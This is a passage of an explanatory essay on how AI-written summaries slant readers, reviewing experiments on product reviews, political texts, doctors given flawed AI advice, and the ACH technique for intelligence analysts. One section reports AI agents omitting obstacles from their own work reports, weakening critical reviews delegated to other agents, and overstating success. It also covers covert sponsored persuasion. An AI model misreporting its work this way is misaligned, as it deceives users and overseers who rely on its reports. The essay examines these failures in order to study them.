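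An anchor can also affect what people talk about. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media platforms. When an AI summary was present, participants wrote better comments that were closer in meaning to the summary, but they engaged less with the threads. Heseltine and colleagues call the summaries "informational anchors". Participants may simply have discussed the points they had just read, so the similarity doesn't prove that their opinions changed. But if every member of a committee raises the points in the summary, the points it left out may never come up.

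### Influence that readers do not notice

Readers who know that a text has influenced them can try to allow for it. After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the AI summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but judging by the change in their ratings, it had influenced them more than the reviews had in about 27 to 28 per cent.

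Participants had some awareness of what had influenced them. The sources they ranked as more helpful tended to be the ones that had moved them more, though the relationship was modest. The comparison is imperfect because a source can influence someone without being helpful, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. When participants were wrong, they tended to underestimate the AI summary's influence.

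One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Someone with that attitude already has the scepticism a warning label is meant to produce, but may still anchor on the summary at the top of the page. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a remedy should make people aware of the influence itself, for example by showing them afterwards which source actually swayed them.

A summary can also mislead readers about the state of a debate even when it appears to sway them less. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 participants read simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. One showed what percentage of commenters agreed or disagreed, and it pushed readers towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. The other described the discussion in prose. In polarised threads, it made readers think opinion was more balanced than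 it was, and they changed their own opinions less.

If a fair reading of the comments would have shifted these readers' opinions, a prose summary that left their opinions unchanged also steered them. A researcher who measured only opinion change would miss this and might have concluded that the prose summaries made readers harder to steer. The equivalent in the hospital example is the summary that gives equal space to both sides when thirty-six of the forty trials found a clear benefit.

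### Which readers resist

Knowing the subject or having a settled opinion only partly protected readers. In the search study, summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who felt less familiar with the topic, while summaries of harms changed attitudes about equally regardless of familiarity. Xu and colleagues had participants rate their own familiarity, and people who feel familiar with raw milk are not necessarily experts on it.

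Trust in AI had a more consistent effect. Readers with more trust in AI moved further on several measures, whichever kind of summary they read. This somewhat supports the advice to be sceptical, but people who trust AI may differ from others in other ways, and no one in the study received a warning.

Readers' political views did not always protect them from an opposing slant. In the experiment with historical accounts, the liberal version moved conservatives by 0.19 points, nearly as much as it moved liberals. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, and the Bayesian analysis strongly supported the absence of an effect on liberals. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written a less persuasive conservative text because the instruction conflicted with the model's political lean. If so, the difference came from the texts and does not show that liberals are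 better at resisting slant.

Conversations with chatbots show a similar pattern. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had participants talk freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased model while forming opinions and making decisions on political tasks. Those who talked with a biased model were more likely to give answers that matched its bias, even when they supported the opposite party. Participants with prior knowledge of AI were influenced slightly less. A model can answer objections in a conversation but not in a summary, so a single short summary would probably influence the same readers no more than these conversations did.

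### Doctors who received wrong advice

The best evidence on professional readers comes from medicine, but it concerns explicit recommendations rather than summaries. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the patients.

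Other doctors, who did not know which group was which, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of the time, respectively. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so these averages probably understate the damage in those three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted the AI, though this was optional.

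Wrong AI advice misleads even experienced professionals, though less than it misleads novices. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

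In every one of these studies, the doctors received an answer, which a ban on recommendations would remove. The trials therefore show the value of such a ban. They also undermine one assumption its defenders make, because trained professionals with the evidence in front of them did not reliably exercise independent judgment. The trials don't establish whether a slanted summary of a patient's record would mislead the same doctors as easily. An omission, unlike a wrong diagnosis, gives them no specific claim to test against the symptoms.

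In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, feedback from doctors suggested that some ignored the AI summaries of medical records entirely after noticing minor inaccuracies. Sceptics predict this kind of resistance, but it depends on a visible mistake, which a slanted summary may not contain. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten doctors, who reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One summary changed a patient's "moderate" heart-valve disease to "severe". The study did not measure whether any of these faults altered a doctor's decision.

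### From opinions to decisions

Almost everything these experiments measured was an opinion, a stated intention or an answer about an imaginary case. In the search study, the effect was most consistent for attitudes and less so for intentions, which people do not always act on. The participants who rated cameras did not spend any money. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a San Diego experiment in which 70 people said they would buy a product in 84 per cent of cases after reading AI summaries and in 52 per cent after reading the original reviews. As far as the report shows, they did not spend any money either.

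High stakes could strengthen or weaken the effect. A minister deciding whether to go to war has more reason to check the sources than someone paid a dollar to take a survey, and has staff to do it. But the minister may also have only ten minutes, secret sources and no independent knowledge of the subject. The experiments on politicians and national security professionals did not use AI summaries. A *d* of about 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore only a guess for officials, though it is a reasonable estimate for ordinary readers who see one summary on a subject of moderate interest.

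The effects could also be smaller or larger with newer models. GPT-4o wrote the texts in the search and history experiments and gave the advice in the trial with 44 doctors, but more capable models have long been available. They might represent their sources more fairly, or they might write slanted summaries that readers find more convincing.

Repeated exposure may matter most, but none of the experiments on slanted summaries tested it. Participants answered straight after reading, so nobody knows how much of the shift would have remained a week later. Suppose, for illustration, that each daily summary with the same slant moves a reader by 0.14 standard deviations. If half of the total effect wears off before the next summary, the total levels off at 0.28. If none of it wears off, ten summaries add up to 1.4, far more than the shift from a slanted text in any of these studies. The daily briefs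 on Iraq show why the difference between these two cases matters, but not which is closer to the truth.

Small shifts can also spread from one person to another. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes a study of language models that edit and add context to social media posts. The models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when researchers told them to preserve the meaning. The researchers found that these changes could accumulate across a network and move opinion more broadly. In an intelligence agency or a hospital, the equivalent would be an AI summary of reports that other staff had written from AI summaries.

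## Whether AI summaries slant in ordinary use

Researchers asked a model to slant most of the slanted summaries in these experiments. The exception was GPT-4o's default account of two historical events, which had an uncertain effect. How much slant readers see in practice depends on what models write when someone simply asks for a summary.

### What the San Diego study measured

The published version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews. Each summary condensed a single review or interview, so the models did not have to choose between documents.

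The sentiment test described earlier used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each source and its summary. The score is the share of summaries whose label differed from the source's.

To test for over-reliance on the opening, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated how similar the summary was to each third of the source, on a scale where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. A summary counted as favouring the opening if

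*similarity to the beginning* > *similarity to the middle* + 0.05

The end of the source does not enter the formula. On average, 26.42 per cent of summaries changed the sentiment and 10.12 per cent favoured the opening. The models differed widely:

| Model | Sentiment changed, reviews | Sentiment changed, interviews | Favoured the opening, reviews | Favoured the opening, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
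| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

An earlier version of the study covered only the first four models and reported averages of 21.86 and 5.94 per cent. Alessa and colleagues added Qwen and Gemma after a peer reviewer asked about them, and these two account for the whole increase. They were the newest models in the group, and Gemma was the largest of the five open-weight models, so newer or larger models did not write more faithful summaries here. But all six are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

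Some of the measured changes are probably classifier errors. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 per cent of reviews and, independently, 8 per cent of summaries, about 15 per cent of pairs would get different labels even when no summary changed the sentiment. The real share of false alarms should be lower, because reviews that are hard to classify tend to have summaries that are too, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. But the measured rate of change for the two Llama models was only about 15 per cent on reviews, and it's hard to know how much of that is real.

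In one of the researchers' examples, a customer praises a Samsung tablet, then complains about its storage and battery, and finally returns it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the customisation and the apps, lists the faults and says that the customer is returning the tablet. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the researchers counted this as a change of sentiment. A shopper who wanted to know what the customer had concluded might still consider the summary fair.

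### Which way the summaries leaned

The earlier version of the study gives the direction of the changes for its four models. In the product reviews, about three-quarters of the changes were towards neutral, most often from positive. Only about 4 per cent of the summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the interviews, the two most common changes were from negative to neutral (9 to 13 per cent of summaries) and from neutral to negative (7 to 9 per cent).

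ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that the models in the San Diego study tend to lean positive, which doesn't fit these figures. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) also describes a "positivity bias" in AI summaries of consumer reviews. Shops' summaries could well differ from those in the San Diego study, since shops use other models and want to sell things.

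Four models usually make praise sound blander without being instructed to. Random errors would partly cancel out, but this slant is consistent. In the hospital's case, such a slant would make a very good drug look ordinary, and might do the same for a dangerous one.

### What "32 per cent more likely" means

The published study also includes the purchase experiment described earlier, in which the figures were 84 per cent for AI summaries and 52 per cent for original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes customers as 32 per cent more likely to buy after reading a summary, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures. The relative increase is about 60 per cent, based on the more exact figures of 83.7 and 52.3 per cent in Live Science. The price that participants were willing to pay rose by only 4.5 per cent.

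The researchers had chosen summaries that made a neutral or negative review positive, so the experiment measured the effect of the roughly 4 per cent of review summaries that did this. It gives little evidence about the rest of the 26 per cent. If 4 in every 100 summaries raise the share of buyers by 32 points, they raise the average across all 100 by about 1.3 points. Summaries that tone down praise are more common and would probably offset some or all of that increase.

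The comparison also cannot separate the effect of slant from the effect of brevity. A summary is shorter and easier to read than a long review, and the experiment had no group that read faithful summaries of the same reviews. Accounts of the task also differ. ScienceBlog describes participants choosing between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If that description is right, 52 per cent is close to an even split, and a modest preference could have decided many of the choices.

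### Eighteen attempts at a remedy

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods for reducing these problems and hallucination. Some helped particular models on particular tasks, but none worked for every model and task. The results for five of the methods, with Llama-3-8B summarising Amazon reviews, come from the earlier version. Coverage here is the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source, so higher is better. Lower is better in the other two columns.

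| Method | Coverage | Favoured the opening | Sentiment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately, at equal length | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Keep the text's unpredictability steady while the model writes | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less probable | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
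| Tell the model to be unbiased | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

All five methods improved coverage, but they also increased the share of summaries that favoured the opening. This is strange, particularly for the method that gives each third of the source an equal number of words. It may be because reviews often name the product and its purpose at the start. Any good summary has to mention these, so it may be scored as biased for including them.

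Making negative words less probable led to the smallest share of changed sentiments. A hospital should still be wary of this result, because a model that is less likely to write "bleeding" or "death" might keep the overall tone of most trial reports but omit the facts the committee most needs.

Telling the model to be unbiased is the simplest remedy, and one most users could try. The instruction was not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment. On the reviews, it barely changed how often summaries altered the sentiment, and it tripled the share that favoured the opening. On the interviews, it reduced changes of sentiment from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent, the best result of any method for that model. Neither result suggests that a general request for fairness helps much with a model of this size, though a more capable one might follow it better.

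### What a neutral summary would be

Both measures assume that a summary should match its source in tone and draw evenly on its beginning and middle. One peer reviewer objected that emphasising certain parts of a text can be reasonable editorial judgment, and that nobody could tell whether the models were unusually biased without comparing them with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts to which editorial judgment should not broadly apply, and that in an interview "all parts are equally valid". The area chair, the academic who weighed the reviews, accepted this for the tone of product reviews but not for interviews. If all parts of an interview were equally valid, the chair wrote, "there would be no point in summarization".

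The chair is right about that. A summary one-tenth as long as its source has to treat some of the material as less important, so a measure that counts every departure from even coverage as bias will flag good summaries as well as bad ones. It is harder to decide what to compare a summary with instead.

Proportional coverage is the simplest baseline. If thirty-six of the forty drug trials found a clear benefit, about nine-tenths of the summary's discussion of results should go to those trials. Trials are easy to count, and two people will usually get the same number. But dividing a 400-word summary equally gives each report ten words, even one that says the drug killed several patients. And if ten of the forty reports describe the same trial, that trial gets ten times the space. Repetition of this kind made a single informant look like many in the daily briefs on Iraq.

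Another baseline is relevance to the decision. A committee that would reject any drug that causes serious bleeding in more than 5 per cent of patients most needs the bleeding rate, even if only three trials measured it. This is closer to what a good human assistant does, but it requires someone to know what the committee is deciding and what its threshold is. A hospital that treats frailer patients may have a different threshold, so whoever defines relevance has already made part of the decision.

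Comparing a summary's readers with people who have read everything avoids this by testing the outcome. Researchers would give one group all forty reports and another group only the summary, then ask both the same question. If the summary's readers are consistently more favourable to the drug, the summary is slanted, even if it covers the trials evenly. The test measures the combined effect of selection, ordering and framing. The purchase experiment was a small version of this test, because some participants read the original reviews. It would need to use randomly chosen summaries to show how much ordinary ones slant.

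For long sources, this baseline requires a great deal of reading time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.14, the effect of GPT-4o's default history, researchers need about 800 people in each group. Forty trial reports contain 80,000 words, which take more than five hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the group with the full reports would spend over 4,000 hours reading. Those readers would also tire, skip pages and anchor on the first reports they opened. Where experts who have read everything disagree, there may be a range of fair summaries and no single neutral one.

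The baselines can give different results for the same summary. One that spends 100 of its 400 words on the only trial with fatal bleeding looks badly lopsided by proportional coverage but may be exactly right by relevance. Readers' judgment comes closest to what people mean by slant, because it tests which conclusion the evidence favours. Proportional coverage takes little effort to measure, so it can serve as a first screen. A summary that fails the screen should be examined more closely before anyone calls it biased.

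### Why a model's summaries might lean

**Position in the input.** Language models do not use all parts of their context window equally well. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered questions more accurately when the answer came near the beginning or end of the material. They also found that shuffling the sentences of a review changed how often the summary altered the review's sentiment. The slant could favour either side if the hospital's trial reports arrive in alphabetical order, but it will favour the drug every time if the manufacturer supplies them with its best results first.

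**Training data.** A model learns which parts of a text matter from the texts it was trained on. Journalists usually put the most important facts at the top of a news story, so a model may have learned to rely on openings partly from news stories. That habit works badly on a customer review whose writer changes their mind halfway through. A model can also pick up the emphasis common in writing on a subject, which may be why GPT-4o's unprompted histories leaned slightly liberal. This slant would tend to recur regardless of the order of the documents.

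**Rewards for pleasing the user.** After initial training, developers reward a model for replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. A rater who hasn't read the forty trial reports can tell whether a summary is clear and confident, but not whether it left out the bleeding. If the user has said they hope to approve the drug, raters may also prefer an agreeable summary to a faithful one.

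*The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) gives some idea of what such rewards can do to human writers. In the experiment, professionals summarised scientific research under different incentives. Those rewarded for attracting clicks or going viral included a smaller amount of accurate information than those rewarded for informing readers. They added new material, often to make the research relatable, but did not include more false information. The experiment doesn't show that models respond to ratings in the same way, but it does show that human summarisers aren't a neutral standard either, because what they leave out depends on what they are paid for.

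**Operators' instructions.** A company that deploys a model can tell it what to favour. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in various ways. The models' persuasion had a large effect on which books people chose. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, the models favoured them only because of their instructions. A conversation allows more persuasion than a summary does, but the same kind of instruction could tell a summariser which trials to put first.

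Slant from the order of documents may average out across many hospitals, but slant from the model's training or an operator's instructions pushes every reader of a product's summaries in the same direction.

### What current models leave out of their own reports

The most relevant findings on late-2026 models concern the reports that AI agents write about their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

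Leaving out sources that the model couldn't read is a form of selection. Suppose a model asked to summarise forty trial reports can't open the three that contain most of the data on bleeding. It might summarise the other thirty-seven faithfully without mentioning the missing files. A reviewer who compared the summary with those thirty-seven reports would find it fair.

The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI tested agents on tasks rather than models condensing documents, but it shows that a newer model can behave better overall and still leave out more of what its user needs to know. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Model size may partly explain why this worked when the San Diego researchers' request for an unbiased summary failed. But "report any file you could not open" is also a much more specific instruction than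 "be unbiased", and a user can check whether the model followed it.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a writer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes something similar in practice. When the writer asked AI agents to review work critically, the agents sometimes passed the job to other agents with instructions that made the reviews much less serious. The writer tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to downplay problems. Some agents' write-ups also convinced reviewers that work had succeeded when it had not. This is one user's experience, not a measured rate, but if the tendency is real, it slants towards the conclusion that all is well.

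### Rules against misleading emphasis

Anthropic, like OpenAI in the Model Spec rules described earlier, forbids its models to mislead people through emphasis. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude must not deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may still choose what to emphasise, for instance to be kind to someone facing bad news, as long as the result doesn't mislead. On contested questions, it should give balanced information but avoid false balance.

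These rules cover more than a ban on recommendations would, since they apply even to a summary in which every sentence is true. But Anthropic's rule on false impressions and OpenAI's rule on omission cover only deliberate deception, and the San Diego study gives no sign that its models were trying to mislead anyone.

A rule learned in training also has to hold in use. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that learns to be candid in conversations about contested politics may therefore be no more careful about which drug trials it includes in a summary.

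Other results from 2026 suggest that this depends on the kind of training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, after its general training on text but before its training on tasks. The kind of document made little difference on realistic tests of chat and agent work. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where training on cases close to a test stopped the bad behaviour on that test but did not reduce it on separate audits. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour carried over better. A developer who wants fair summaries might therefore do better to teach a model why omissions mislead people than to train it on examples, though none of these results comes from a test of summaries.

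Developers may also find it harder to learn why a model left something out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model selects from forty trial reports this way, the bleeding may not appear in its written reasoning, and an engineer who reads that reasoning will not learn whether the model missed the result or judged it unimportant.

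## Whether structured analytic techniques help

Readers could try to resist slant by reasoning more systematically. Intelligence agencies teach their analysts to do this with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures, such as a matrix or a checklist, meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. A 2004 US law requires analysts to use them, and the National Intelligence University researcher who warned about AI's influence on how analysts frame problems also wants more structure. But their designers assumed that analysts would have access to the reports, while someone reading an AI summary has only the information it includes.

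### The case for structure

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the best-known technique and explained it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999). He thought most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they have enough. But much of this evidence would fit other answers equally well. A high temperature, for example, shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer called evidence *diagnostic* if it helps distinguish between hypotheses.

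Few people can compare five hypotheses and a dozen reports in their heads, so Heuer had analysts write them down in a matrix. The matrix forces analysts to consider alternatives they would otherwise neglect. It also leaves an audit trail of what they considered and how they interpreted it, which colleagues who disagree can use to find exactly where they differ. The US National Academies list better teamwork as another aim.

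*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 pilot study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes other common techniques. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and question each item. In structured brainstorming, a group generates ideas before judging them. Analysts can also list indicators, which are observable events that would show a situation changing, and review the list regularly.

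Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who later wrote a handbook of such techniques, argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to address a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to work. The US government's 2009 Tradecraft Primer called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence. Face validity is a good reason to test a technique, but it can't show that the technique works.

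### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer's procedure runs as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. Reject a hypothesis only if there is evidence against it, not because there is none for it.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions. For each hypothesis, ask what you would expect to see if it were true, and note anything that is missing.
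3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary. Remove items that do not help to separate them, and keep those items on a separate list.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
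6. Find the few items that drive the conclusion, and ask whether they could be wrong, misleading or incomplete.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

In step 5, the analyst tries to disprove each hypothesis instead of following the usual habit of collecting support, because a long list of evidence can fit several hypotheses but a single solid fact may rule one out. Heuer used the number of inconsistencies only to rank the hypotheses roughly, and insisted that the analyst make the decision. A later version of the method scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and adds up only the negative scores.

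### The ten reports in a matrix

The table applies this to the policymaker who has five alarming and five reassuring reports about a possible attack. The reports' contents are invented. C means consistent with the hypothesis and I means inconsistent.

| Report | Attack | No attack | In the AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops have gathered near the border | C | I | Yes |
| The army has cancelled leave | C | I | Yes |
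| Border units have drawn extra ammunition | C | I | Yes |
| Field hospitals have opened near the border | C | I | Yes |
| Military radio traffic has doubled | C | I | No |
| Trade talks are going ahead | I | C | Yes |
| The government has not called up reserves | I | C | No |
| Border crossings remain open | I | C | No |
| Embassy families are staying | I | C | No |
| The air force is keeping to its normal schedule | I | C | No |
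| **Inconsistencies, all ten reports** | 5 | 5 | |
| **Inconsistencies, the five in the summary** | 1 | 4 | |

The hypotheses tie when the policymaker scores all ten reports, but an attack looks much more likely when only the five in the summary are scored. Counting inconsistencies agrees with Bayes's rule here because the reports are equally strong. Each one doubles or halves the odds of an attack, so a gap of three gives odds of 2³, or 8:1. A reader who trusted the summary reached the same odds without a matrix. The policymaker can therefore score the reports perfectly and still reproduce the summary's slant.

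Loaded wording can also affect the scores in the matrix. If the summary's wording leads the policymaker to score the four alarming reports −2 against "no attack" instead of −1, the totals become −1 for an attack and −8 for no attack. The order of the items should matter less, because the policymaker has to score every item, including the last.

ACH can help more with hypotheses that a summary never mentions, such as a coup in the neighbouring country. Suppose a colleague suggests a coup in step 1. All five reassuring reports fit it, and so do all the alarming ones except the field hospitals at the border. Of the ten reports, one is inconsistent with a coup, five with an attack and five with "neither". Of the five in the summary, one is inconsistent with a coup and one with an attack. ACH has led the analyst to consider a neglected explanation, but the summary omits most of the reports that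 would have distinguished it from an attack.

The scoring rule ignores how rare coups are. It also ignores supporting evidence, so a hypothesis that strongly fits four items and strongly conflicts with one scores −2 and loses to a vague hypothesis that fits nothing in particular and conflicts mildly with one.

### What happened when analysts used ACH

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported the first trial of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Among its 24 participants, ACH reduced the bias in those without experience of intelligence work but not in those with it, who had shown less bias to begin with.

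Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, picked at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem in their own way and took the course afterwards.

Analysts had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They received twelve facts about him, such as his language and whether he had a job, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each characteristic. They also knew each tribe's share of the population: Acanda 5 per cent, Bango 20, Conda 30 and Dengo 45. If the twelve facts are independent, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 46 per cent for Conda, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda.

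| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
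| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The totals are lower where analysts did not write enough for the researchers to judge.)

In the trial, ACH made analysts more thorough but no more accurate, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With groups of this size, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if ACH had raised the share of correct answers from a third to nearly three-quarters.

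Population shares help to explain the result. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how well the twelve facts alone fit that tribe. The ratios are 1.6 for Acanda, about 1.5 for Conda, and roughly 0.7 for each of the others. The facts fit Acanda and Conda about equally well, and Conda is the better answer mainly because it is six times as large. ACH has no step for considering population shares, and nearly everyone who used it ignored them.

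The analysts did not follow the technique closely either. Only 5 of the 25 chose a tribe by counting the evidence against each one, as their training required. Another 19 combined evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues consider combining both the better strategy because it discards less information.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH with vaguer evidence, which may be closer to real intelligence. In the study, 227 Canadian graduates judged six cases about suspected gang members, using evidence that was expressed in words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. ACH again brought no advantage on several tests of consistency, and people who used it tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one.

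Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment they ran with a third colleague. People using ACH received two pieces of evidence that always agreed, so the second added nothing. They tended to score both as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. If an AI summary presents one informant's claim as three separate reports, the claim gets three rows in an ACH matrix, and the scoring rule counts it three times.

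### Order effects and the shape of the matrix

Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith tested ACH in 2019 and found that it reduced neither order effects nor confirmation bias, even though users have to score every row, which ought to reduce the influence of whatever comes first. Whitesmith used the version of ACH that the British government teaches its intelligence staff, and a scenario adapted from the real intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit (a *d* of 0.5), so it is weak evidence that ACH does nothing. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on whether participants considered information credible.

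*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools earlier experiments, finds that order effects probably depend on how much information people receive, what type it is, whether they have to recall it and whether they must answer for their conclusions. A plain list removes the need for recall just as well as a matrix does, because both keep the evidence on the page.

The usual layout of the ACH matrix may even lead people to neglect opposing evidence. Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), gave 161 students and staff at a British university problems with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. In one problem, anyone who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and anyone who also considered opposing evidence would choose B.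 Most people who saw the usual matrix chose A, as did most who read the evidence as text. When the researchers put the hypotheses in rows but kept the scores the same, most chose B.

The same article also reports evidence on whether analysts have the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, two-thirds weighed both supporting and opposing evidence. About 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence and 15 per cent only on opposing evidence. Those who weighed both were also the most likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

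People who read a slanted summary need to look for what it leaves out. One trial came close to testing whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) encourages this. Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a scenario that pointed to a suspect's guilt and let them choose further questions to ask. Students trained in ACH mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, but so did a control group that had only read about cognitive bias.

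*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found seven articles covering six experiments, and concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for judgment quality and may harm it, although parts of it might help. The review recommends that agencies stop requiring analysts to learn or use ACH. One of its two authors, David Mandel, also worked on several of the unfavourable trials, so the review isn't entirely independent of them. Still, no clear gain in accuracy across six experiments is a weak result for a technique that agencies have taught for decades.

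### Recalibrating and averaging judgments

The analysts who tried to identify the captured man's tribe also gave each tribe a probability. He belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have totalled 100 per cent, but they averaged 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Analysts using ACH did worse on both measures, though both differences could be due to chance.

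In a companion analysis, the researchers corrected the analysts' probabilities afterwards instead of trying to improve their reasoning. They replaced each set of four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100. If an analyst had given 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which total 120, the correction subtracted five points from each. This reduced the average error across the 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected figures then reduced it to 9. Small groups were enough for most of the gain from averaging, and groups of three were enough for much of it.

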